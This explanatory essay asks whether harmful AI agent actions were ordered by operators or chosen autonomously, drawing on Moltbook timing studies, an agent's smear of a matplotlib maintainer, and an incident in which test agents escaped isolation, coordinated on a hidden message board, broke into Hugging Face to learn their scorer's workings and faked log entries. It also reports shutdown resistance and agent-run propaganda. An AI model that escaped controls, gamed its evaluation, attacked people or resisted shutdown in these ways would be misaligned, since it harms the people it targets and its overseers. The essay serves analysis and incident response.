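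Statisticians have also learned to work with non-identifiable models. Allman and colleagues show that in one such model, which biologists use to classify bacteria, the parameter values that can't be identified are so rare that they hardly matter. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, found that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere in another broad class of models, but that the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of observed variables. This is encouraging for someone who studies many agents or posts, but it won't help someone with a single post and five observables.

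A careful operator could try to defeat all these methods by telling an agent to post exactly what it would have posted anyway. Every piece of evidence would then be equally likely whether the agent was directed or autonomous, and the 30% would never change. But the operator would gain nothing, because to get their way they have to make some outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been. An observer can look for that difference, though they seldom know what the agent would have done without the instruction, and the operator may need only one well-chosen act.

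### Reactions too fast for a human

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be autonomous. A slow response is not evidence either way, because the agent's scheduler may have started the agent late.

Suppose a company announces its bankruptcy at noon and an agent mocks it four seconds later. Nobody could have read the news and ordered the post that quickly, but an operator could have told the agent a week earlier, "Whenever this company has bad news, make fun of it." The operator would then have directed the post without knowing about the bankruptcy. A fast reaction is therefore good evidence that nobody dictated the reply, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for one.

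For their conjecture, Zerhoudi and colleagues also assume that operators set their instructions before the observer starts watching, which is why a surprise can be informative. They say the argument extends to live feedback from the operator, which would make the observer's job harder except in the first moments after a surprise.

They also assume that the observer cannot see the agent's configuration, and they accept that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing system prompts. The conjecture covers only what X contains, so their conclusion that more data cannot resolve the uncertainty holds for more posts, votes and replies, but not necessarily for an operator's messages or a vendor's logs.

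### Why full logs may not settle it

An investigator with complete records, including the system prompt, the memory files and every model call, would know what the operator wrote but might still not know whether the operator "instructed" the act. For example, an operator who gives an agent a combative personality and asks it to defend a project's reputation has neither ordered a smear nor ruled one out.

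People seem to find this vagueness useful. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants a series of die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a program to report for them. Others delegated by setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

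A log from the dial group would contain a setting but no instruction to lie. Even with complete records, the researchers had to add a sensible rule of their own to count the cheats: any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. The writers classified 25% of the instructions as requests for cheating, a language model classified 26% that way, and independent human readers classified 40%. Nearly all of the gap between writers and readers came from instructions that the readers took as requests for partial cheating. The writers may have judged their own instructions too kindly, or the readers may have been too suspicious. People who could read the full instructions still disagreed about what the instructions asked for.

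Agents also take many actions for each instruction. Lebanon24 cites research by BeyondTrust, a security company, in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests over four weeks, or nearly ten commands per request. No human ordered most of these commands individually, so an investigator has to decide which ones the request covered.

Whether an action appears directed or autonomous may also depend on what an auditor asks about it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes a method that can trace the same action to different sources for different questions. For example, the operator's goal may explain why an agent sent an email, while the agent's personality file explains why the email was rude. There is no accepted formula for converting such explanations into shares of responsibility. *HANSARD* (2026) cites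 a study with human participants in which no formal measure of causal responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always show whether its action was directed or autonomous either. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown in a test. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. That is probably the simplest explanation, but a clear order could also override a real tendency to resist.

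Three US agencies nonetheless treated the distinction as yes-or-no on 16 October 2026, when they defined a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaches limits its operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so a hijacked agent's actions count as instructed. Lebanon24 relays BeyondTrust's objection that responders usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident happens. Better logs would help, but the customer-retention agent that ends up harassing people would be hard to classify even with every log available.

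### Hired hands and AI agents

Long before AI, people could avoid blame for their orders by keeping them vague and private. A landlord who wants his tenants out can pay a man to "sort it out" and avoid asking how. When the tenants find their windows broken, they can't tell whether the landlord ordered it, the man thought of it himself, or he had his own grudge.

The most important difference is probably that the hired man can talk. Police can question him and offer him leniency, and he may boast or blackmail the landlord. He may also turn the job down and remember who offered it. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%.

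Those stakes were small, the models included GPT-4 and other old models, and a firm ban on the specific kind of cheating reduced compliance considerably. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about serious crimes and current models. But an operator whose model refuses can try another, and perhaps only the vendor will ever know about the attempt.

An agent can also give an account of what it did, but the operator's instructions may have shaped that account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security executive, advises companies to treat such accounts as claims rather than evidence.

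The operator is worse off than the landlord in one respect. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A hint in a pub leaves no record, but a prompt is text that the operator and perhaps a vendor have stored. The operator can delete their copy, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, or hand over only part of it. *HANSARD* points out that tamper-evident logs can prove that nobody altered the entries, but not that the entries are complete.

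A secret also becomes harder to keep as an employer hires more people. If each person has an independent 5% chance of giving the employer away, the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 64%. Twenty copies of an AI agent can't confide in a friend or take a plea deal. However, copies with the same instructions may behave alike, which gives an observer a pattern to look for.

An AI agent can act on many systems overnight before its operator looks at any of the results, whereas a hired person does one job at a time and can call their employer if it goes wrong. Agents will therefore cause more harm that no operator ordered or foresaw. This makes "it acted on its own" a more plausible excuse for an agent's operator than for a person's employer, and an operator who did order the harm can use the same excuse.

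Motive is also less useful as evidence with AI agents than with people. If a man with no connection to the tenants breaks their windows, the police will ask who paid him. An AI agent has no life outside its training and configuration, so its lack of a personal grudge is weaker evidence that someone directed it.

### When an autonomous act looks like an order

People can also mistake an AI's autonomous action for a human plan. In one of the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to do this, but a maintainer who sees several apparent people asking for the same bad change would reasonably suspect that someone had planned an attack. TechRadar also reports a case from Anthropic in which a model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia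 police and nobody detected it for 72 days. An officer who reads such a tip will naturally assume that a person decided to send it.

Confusing directed and autonomous actions could be especially dangerous between governments. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government healthcare system, and OpenAI told the government in September. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI asked what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. She wants a channel for each side to convince the other that its agents had acted autonomously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that when countries have little trust in each other, people would not know whether they were seeing a fault in a model or a deliberate action.

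Such a channel would let officials talk quickly, but a denial sent through it would prove very little. A government that had ordered the hack would send much the same message as one that hadn't, so the denial shouldn't make the other side less suspicious. To reduce suspicion, the government would have to offer evidence that a guilty one couldn't easily produce, such as records of the agent's run from a source the other side trusts.

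## Which evidence can still tell directed from autonomous behaviour?

Most people trying to tell whether somebody directed an agent have no trusted records. They have to rely on public evidence of when the agent acted, what it wrote and which other accounts acted alongside it. The largest attempts to do this have studied activity on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, and people are meant to take part only through agents they have configured. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, recruiting for a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity".

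Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. As *The Moltbook Illusion* recounts, roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, an average of 88 each. Most of these people may have run only one or two. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so a few people with a simple script could account for most of the total. The news site 404 Media found that the open database also let people post as any agent, so some posts may have involved no AI.

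The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 posts from the first three days and concluded that the line between human and AI authorship was "fundamentally ambiguous". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li of Tsinghua University thought timing could distinguish the two more clearly.

### Measuring an agent's rhythm

OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, known as its heartbeat, and Moltbook's instruction file set at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself will post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so whenever they like and breaks the rhythm. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures how uneven the intervals are:

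CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

An agent that posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 hours. Dividing by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.16. A second agent with gaps of 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5 and 6 hours also has a mean gap of 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.5 hours and its CoV about 1.13. Both agents posted six times in 20 hours, so counting posts would not distinguish them.

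Li counts a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence, and leaves values in between undecided. The calculation excludes comments because agents often write them in response to others. The later version of the paper, which covers fourteen days, also excludes authors with fewer than five posts, who make up 82% of the 55,932 authors. Of the 9,838 who remain, 15.3% look autonomous and 54.8% look human-influenced.

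Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The earliest anti-human post came from an account in the undecided range. The accounts that first mentioned secret languages and "my human", a phrase agents used for their owners, had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that people had driven these stories, since none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

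This evidence is weaker than it seems. Li could classify only four of the six originators, and in that version 26.5% of all classified accounts looked autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 29% of the time. The method of finding origins is also crude, because it takes the first post that contains a keyword such as "awareness" or "existence". The supposed origin of the consciousness craze was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which later agents may never have read.

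### Regular dictation and irregular autonomy

If an operator writes thirty advertisements and tells an agent to publish the next one each time it wakes, the CoV will be close to zero and the agent will look autonomous, although a human wrote every word. Li accepts that operators could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that they would lose flexibility. Someone who wants a steady stream of advertising doesn't need much flexibility, and may well schedule posts for convenience, without meaning to fool a researcher.

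The method can also miss autonomous agents that are selective about when they post. Agents decide at each heartbeat whether they have anything to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of its earlier choices, its long-run CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of about 0.71, which is in the undecided range. To get below 0.5 and count as autonomous, it has to post at more than three-quarters of them.

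Many accounts may not have followed the four-hour heartbeat. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14,122 of 34,905 accounts exceeded a rate of ten posts an hour. Some of these may have posted only a few times in quick succession, but a four-hour timer would not easily explain even that. People may have been prompting the agents, or the operators may have run their own scripts.

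Brach and colleagues also cite an analysis that found activity peaking during North American and European business hours, and infer that people triggered most of the posting. This is plausible, but autonomous agents could show the same pattern, because they stop posting when their owners close their laptops for the night and they respond to other users, who have daily rhythms of their own. Shambaugh plotted MJ Rathbun's activity by time of day and wrote, in the third post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the pattern seemed to reflect the habits of the US users the agent was answering more than its own.

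### The shutdown as a test

Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the open database. When it returned on 3 February, every agent's login had stopped working, and a human had to reconnect each agent. Li treats this as a natural experiment, and the later version of the paper uses it as the main validation of the timing method. 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

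The 36.9% matches the overall share in the first version of the paper, which classified anyone with three or more posts. The later version requires five posts and covers a longer period, and its overall share is 54.8%. If the 87.7% stayed the same, the difference would still be large, though it would shrink from about 51 percentage points to about 33.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself can make an agent look irregular, because Li discards gaps of less than a second but keeps long ones. If an agent posts exactly every four hours apart from one 44-hour silence, the paper's figure for the length of the shutdown, its CoV is 10√n ÷ (n + 11), where n is the number of four-hour gaps. With 20 such gaps, the CoV is 1.44, so Li's method would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The CoV stays above 1 for anything from 3 to 76 four-hour gaps, which covers almost any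 four-hourly agent that posted both before and after the shutdown in a fourteen-day study. The effect may be larger, because the paper's start and end times for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart.

Every early returner who had posted before the shutdown has this long gap in their record, while accounts that never came back, or joined later, do not. The comparison could therefore show a big difference even if timing had nothing to do with human involvement. Li has published the code and data, so somebody could check this by recalculating each early returner's CoV using only posts from before the shutdown. Until somebody does, the shutdown is weak evidence that the method works. The labels also seem to depend on the period chosen, since the share of apparently autonomous accounts ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% across Li's time windows.

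Even if such a check confirms the 87.7% figure, it may be only weak evidence about whether humans directed the agents. A human had to reconnect every agent, so the agents that returned early were those whose operators quickly noticed the disconnection. An operator can watch an agent closely and still let it make all its own choices.

Li had hoped other evidence would support the timing results. The first version reported that accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional material and more often belonged to X accounts with no followers. In the later version, timing has an association of only 0.04 with content and with ownership, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and Li now describes these as separate aspects of behaviour. The 15.3% and 54.8% figures are therefore based on timing alone. Li also had no accounts whose true status was known, and suggests controlled experiments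 to fill this gap. Researchers could run some agents that follow dictation and some that choose for themselves, then test whether the method distinguishes them.

### Comparing groups of accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the same forum. They argue that nobody can tell from a single post's visible features whether a human directed it, and they didn't try to classify individual agents. They scored 46,872 agents on five signals: reputation, a verified email address, a proven link to an owner's outside account, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the ratio of comments to posts. They then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.

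High-scoring agents took part in 2.31 communities on average, compared with 1.15 for low-scoring agents. Low-scoring agents wrote in a more uniform style and were much more likely to be one-shot accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested four behavioural differences, and the largest was that low-scoring agents posted more regularly. They measured this with burstiness, which runs from −1 for perfectly even gaps to 1 for extreme bursts. The averages were −0.33 for low-scoring agents and −0.02 for high-scoring ones, which correspond to CoVs of roughly 0.5 and 0.95 on the usual formula.

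By Li's thresholds, a typical agent from the less trustworthy group is right at the edge of "autonomous". This may be partly an artefact, because an account with only two or three posts has few gaps between posts and can easily look regular by chance. Spam probably also explains some of it, because a script on a timer posts very regularly even though the person who wrote it may have chosen every word it posts.

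Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that large groups allow precise estimates, citing the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For a yes-or-no trait, the chance of an error larger than e in a sample of n agents is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). With 18,750 agents in a group, the measured share will be within one percentage point of the true one at least 95% of the time. However, the formula assumes that the agents are independent, which is false on a forum where one person can run hundreds of them. The study establishes that well-verified and poorly verified accounts behave differently, but measuring that difference precisely doesn't show what share of the posts in either group a human directed, and nobody knows that share.

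Agents sometimes reveal more in what they write. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the posts for patterns that suggest private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity, and found them in 26.8% of posts. Brach and colleagues ran a dedicated tool for detecting personal data over their own collection from Moltbook, and it masked something in only 0.47% of text fields. The two teams defined private information differently and counted different things, but such a wide gap suggests that the first search produced many false matches. A genuine leak could be very useful for tracing the operator, but it usually wouldn't reveal whether the operator asked for the post.

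### The attack on Shambaugh in detail

The MJ Rathbun case is a good test of these methods because investigators had several kinds of evidence about one act. The case began when Shambaugh found a way to make part of matplotlib slightly faster. He measured the gain and wrote up the change as a "good first issue", a task set aside for newcomers to learn on. He says in his second post about the attack, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

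The agent submitted the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the submission was clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and an agent gains nothing from a beginner's exercise. (The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine, so they would have rejected the code anyway.) The agent replied with a link to its attack. It later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

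With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh traced the agent's GitHub activity over 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and found that it had acted at regular intervals. While the operator was still silent, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to stop wasting effort on arguments, but that this guidance came only after the incident. In the same comment, it appeared to claim that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

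Shambaugh's fourth post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's own statement, which is not much clearer. The operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but almost certainly left out a "not", because the surrounding lines are denials. They wrote that when the agent reported the criticism, they replied only, "you should act more professional". They left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its writer controlled the account but doesn't help establish what they had ordered.

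Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, but much of his evidence bears only on whether a human was posing as an agent. The speed of the research, the invented facts and the machine-like prose make it unlikely that a person wrote the attack by hand, but an agent under orders would have worked just as fast and made the same mistakes. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes and spelling errors, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes, so a person probably wrote the statement and software probably wrote the posts. This fits equally well whether or not someone ordered the attack.

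Little evidence separates an ordered attack from an unordered one. The agent apologised, attacked nobody else and had little reason to expect an audience, which all favour autonomy over a troll. But the operator stayed silent for six days and then hid their name, which favours an ordered attack. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, which created a way to profit from the attention, though Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. Each of these facts could fit either explanation. For example, an operator who ordered the attack and then lost their nerve might have ordered the apology too. The matching versions of the personality file that the agent and the operator published aren't independent confirmation, because the operator controlled both accounts.

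Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of the personality file, which would have shown who added each line and when. That history, together with the operator's messages during the 59 hours, would have been more useful evidence than any analysis of timestamps.

Shambaugh's fourth post also shows how a timing result can change meaning as people repeat it. As evidence for the human-in-disguise theory, he cites an early Tsinghua study that attributed 54% of Moltbook activity to "humans masquerading as bots". This is almost certainly Li's 54.8%, which is the share of authors Li could classify whose posts came at irregular intervals, not a share of activity. Shambaugh did add that he was unsure whether the figure referred to people prompting agents or to something more manual.

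Timing can show whether a human was at the keyboard when an agent acted, but not whether a human wanted the result. MJ Rathbun's operator says they usually sent questions such as "any blog updates?" Such a question might set off a post at an odd hour and raise the agent's CoV, even though the operator had no say in its topic.

### When agents act together

Investigators who can't learn much from one account often look for several that act together. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of those Li had collected by 5 February. Their share across the whole forum may have been much smaller, since Brach and colleagues collected 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

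That is probably right, because 99.8% of the comments with readable timestamps came on a single day, and four strangers are unlikely to have picked the same day. Close timing alone would be weaker evidence, since two strangers who had downloaded the same script for working through the newest posts would also often comment close together. It is less certain that this was a "deliberate flooding campaign", as Li calls it, because somebody who started a badly written script and forgot about it could have produced much the same flood.

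Agents can also coordinate without anyone telling them how. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network modelled on X. A University of Southern California news article, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), describes the set-up. Of 50 agents, 40 played ordinary users and 10 were told to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The researchers didn't script the tactics. In one condition the 10 agents knew only the goal; in another they also knew who their teammates were; and in a third they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

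The agents coordinated almost as strongly when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held strategy sessions. They amplified each other's posts, settled on the same talking points and reused whatever had worked. One agent explained that it wanted to retweet a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. Results were consistent in a larger simulation with 500 agents.

People chose the candidate, the hashtag and the team, so the posts were directed, like those in Olejnik's simulation, despite the news article's headline that the agents coordinated "Without Human Direction". An operator who gives one instruction at the start doesn't need to send any more, so investigators who search for orders passing between a person and the accounts during the campaign could find nothing. The researchers suggest that platforms look at how accounts behave as a group, for instance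 whether they share the same content or quickly reinforce each other. That might expose the campaign, but it wouldn't show whether the operator gave the agents a careful plan or a one-line goal.

Agents can also behave alike without sharing an operator. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of Moltbook posts used the "my human" framing. Moltbook's own instruction file suggested that agents share "something you helped your human with today", and agents belonging to thousands of unconnected people may have read that line. An outsider might still have suspected a campaign. Similarly, if a hundred people ask copies of the same model to comment on the same news story, many of the comments may make the same points in similar words.

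Matching names can mislead in the same way. Li found that 31% of the agents in the first sample belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name. The 167 agents called some version of "coalition_node" look like one person's work, but the 125 whose base name was "Gpt" could easily belong to people who don't know each other.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to separate imitation from coincidence by tracking when agents in different communities began to mention particular tools and techniques. They compared the real pattern with 1,000 versions in which they shuffled the dates but not which agent posted in which community. Mentions of harmless tools, and of tools with both good and bad uses, were more clustered in time than chance would explain, but mentions of risky techniques, such as exploits, were not. They acknowledge that this clustering doesn't show whether agents were copying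 each other or had similar prompts.

Similar wording is weak evidence of a single operator, because accounts run by different people are likely to sound alike if they share a model or instruction file. Better evidence would be details that unconnected people would hardly ever share, such as the same payment address, a link published nowhere else, or near-simultaneous comments on hundreds of posts. Even these would show only who runs the accounts, not whether that person directed what the accounts did.

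### Can people tell by watching?

*Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell, by watching a humanoid robot, if a person or an AI system is controlling it. (Xiang Li, the first author, is not the Li of the Moltbook study.) Fifty people recruited online watched eight clips, each about 5 to 40 seconds long, in which either a remote human operator or an AI system controlled the robot's speech, facial expressions and gestures. The robot had the same voice and face in both cases. Participants rated who was in control on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human).

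The average ratings for human and AI control differed by 0.34 points. A small study can miss a larger difference, so Li and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference above a chosen size, in this case 2 points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.98 to 1.67, inside those limits (p = 0.021). So on average, these viewers could barely tell human control from AI control, if at all.

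The researchers call the study preliminary, and with only eight short clips, the result may depend on which moments they recorded. Longer conversations might give viewers more evidence. Viewers who guessed "AI" often mentioned rigid timing and repetitive movement. Li's Moltbook method also relies on the intuition that machines behave more regularly than people, and it has the same weakness when a machine varies its timing.

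Even a viewer who got every clip right would have known only who was controlling the robot at that moment, not whether someone had told the AI beforehand what to say.

### The signals compared

An investigator can trace operators more effectively with a vendor's help. For example, they can plant a canary, a distinctive signal in content the agent will read, and search the vendor's logs for it. The table covers what people can learn without that help. Its last column lists ordinary choices that operators make for convenience or cost, not necessarily to hide anything.

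| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show | How ordinary choices blur it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even gaps between posts | A timer probably triggered them | Who chose the content | Scheduling posts in advance; letting the agent skip some heartbeats |
| Days of activity without a break | No single person did it all by hand | What orders the agent had at the start, or received along the way | Leaving an agent running; sharing an account |
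| A reply faster than anyone could type | Nobody dictated that reply | Whether a standing instruction covered it | Giving general instructions; using a slow timer |
| Time of day | When the operator, or the people the agent answers, are awake | Which of these explains the pattern | Running the agent on a laptop that sleeps at night |
| Style and punctuation | Whether a person or software probably wrote the text | Who wanted it written | Asking a model to polish a draft; switching models |
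| Verification and reputation | How groups of accounts differ | Whether a human directed a particular post | Opening a new account for a new project |
| Similar wording across accounts | A common source of some kind | Whether that source is an operator, a model or an instruction file | Using a popular model with default settings |
| Repeated near-simultaneous actions | A shared script, and probably a shared operator | Whether the operator intended the result | Using a script that many others use |
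| The operator's own statement | Control of the account, if it appears there | Whether it is true or complete | Deleting an old machine; keeping no earlier versions of files |

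## What goes wrong when responders do not know who decided?

When an AI agent attacks a company, the company has to respond within hours, and some of what it should do depends on whether anyone told the agent to attack. Researchers can spend months on that question. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best case for studying this problem, because the victim and the operator each published an account of the same few days, and outside investigators then read the agents' reasoning.

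### The attack as Hugging Face saw it

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company had shut them out by Monday 13 July. They had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to the company's services. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events to work from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. By then the company had closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to law enforcement.

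Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses assumed that someone had deliberately turned a model against the company. In fact, the models' own developer had reduced their safeguards for a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company probably couldn't have worked this out from its own logs.

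A similar confusion hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face's first steps were right no matter who had decided on the attack, since a stolen password needs replacing in any case. But it couldn't stop the agents at their source, because it didn't know what the source was.

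### How two investigations met

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the break-in. Its August technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of a software service that the agents used. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

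The responders treated the problem as a software fault. They were partly right, but this approach left in place models that would look for another fault. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its systems, but at first nobody connected this with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

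The link emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, then warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI machine. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the source by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials. OpenAI (2026) made the link public on 21 July.

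OpenAI's involvement was identified quickly, four days after disclosure, but this depended on OpenAI finding the files and choosing to call. A less honest operator could have deleted the files and said nothing. The machine name alone would not have shown who was responsible, because it was consistent with an attack by OpenAI, an attack on OpenAI, or an attempt to frame OpenAI.

The delay also did harm. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until the evening of 19 July. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the service. Even after OpenAI knew the cause, halting the models took time. It reported that the main model family was shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

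### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in its July statement that the aim was to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face reached a similar view in a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline describes the intrusion as an attempt by agents to cheat the evaluation after inferring that Hugging Face might host the reference solutions.

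Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, came to a somewhat different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

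Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to generate the code that would prove success on any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in a forbidden way, so they broke into a company to look for information about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

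No victim could have guessed this motive, and the right fix depends on it. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have responded by hiding the answers better. But the agents already had a way to generate answers, so it would probably help more to remove impossible tasks and train models to stop when the permitted method fails.

The investigators also found that the human instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specified weakness in each target and warned that other approaches would fail, so the attack was autonomous in the sense used here. Even so, most of the agents were following another agent's plan, because agents on the board handed out assignments. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Someone who read only one agent's record might see the agent receive an order,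 acknowledge it and commit a crime, and conclude that a person was in charge.

This account is the most detailed available, but it has weaknesses. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. An operator's records are much better evidence than a victim's, but an agent with enough access can tamper with the operator's records too.

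### Four causes and four responses

Once the immediate danger is over, responders have to deal with whatever caused the act, or it may happen again. Each cell in the table shows the right response if the diagnosis matches the cause, or what is lost if it doesn't.

| True cause | Diagnosis: directed | Diagnosis: autonomous | Diagnosis: hijacked | Diagnosis: hidden disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
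| Directed: the operator ordered it | Right: find and stop the person | The person moves to another model and carries on | Responders treat the culprit as a victim | Other customers lose the model; the culprit picks another |
| Autonomous: the agent chose it | Police hunt for someone who gave no order while the agent keeps running | Right: halt the agent and repair the model | Engineers look for planted text that isn't there | Customers lose a model that a smaller repair might have fixed |
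| Hijacked: an outsider planted instructions | An innocent operator takes the blame and the outsider stays free | Developers retrain the model while the planted text catches other agents | Right: close the injection route | Customers lose the model, and the same text may work on its replacement |
| Hidden disposition: training built it in | An innocent operator takes the blame and other copies stay in use | Developers correct the one act they saw and miss the rest | One operator blocks an input that wasn't the cause | Right: withdraw the model |

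OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July closely resembles the mistake in the autonomous row. Nobody had planted instructions, but responders closed a route and did not change the model's behaviour.

Responders don't always have to choose a diagnosis before acting. Stopping the agent, saving its records and replacing credentials make sense under all four diagnoses, and these steps cause little disruption compared with a second attack. Police can look for a person while engineers search for planted text.

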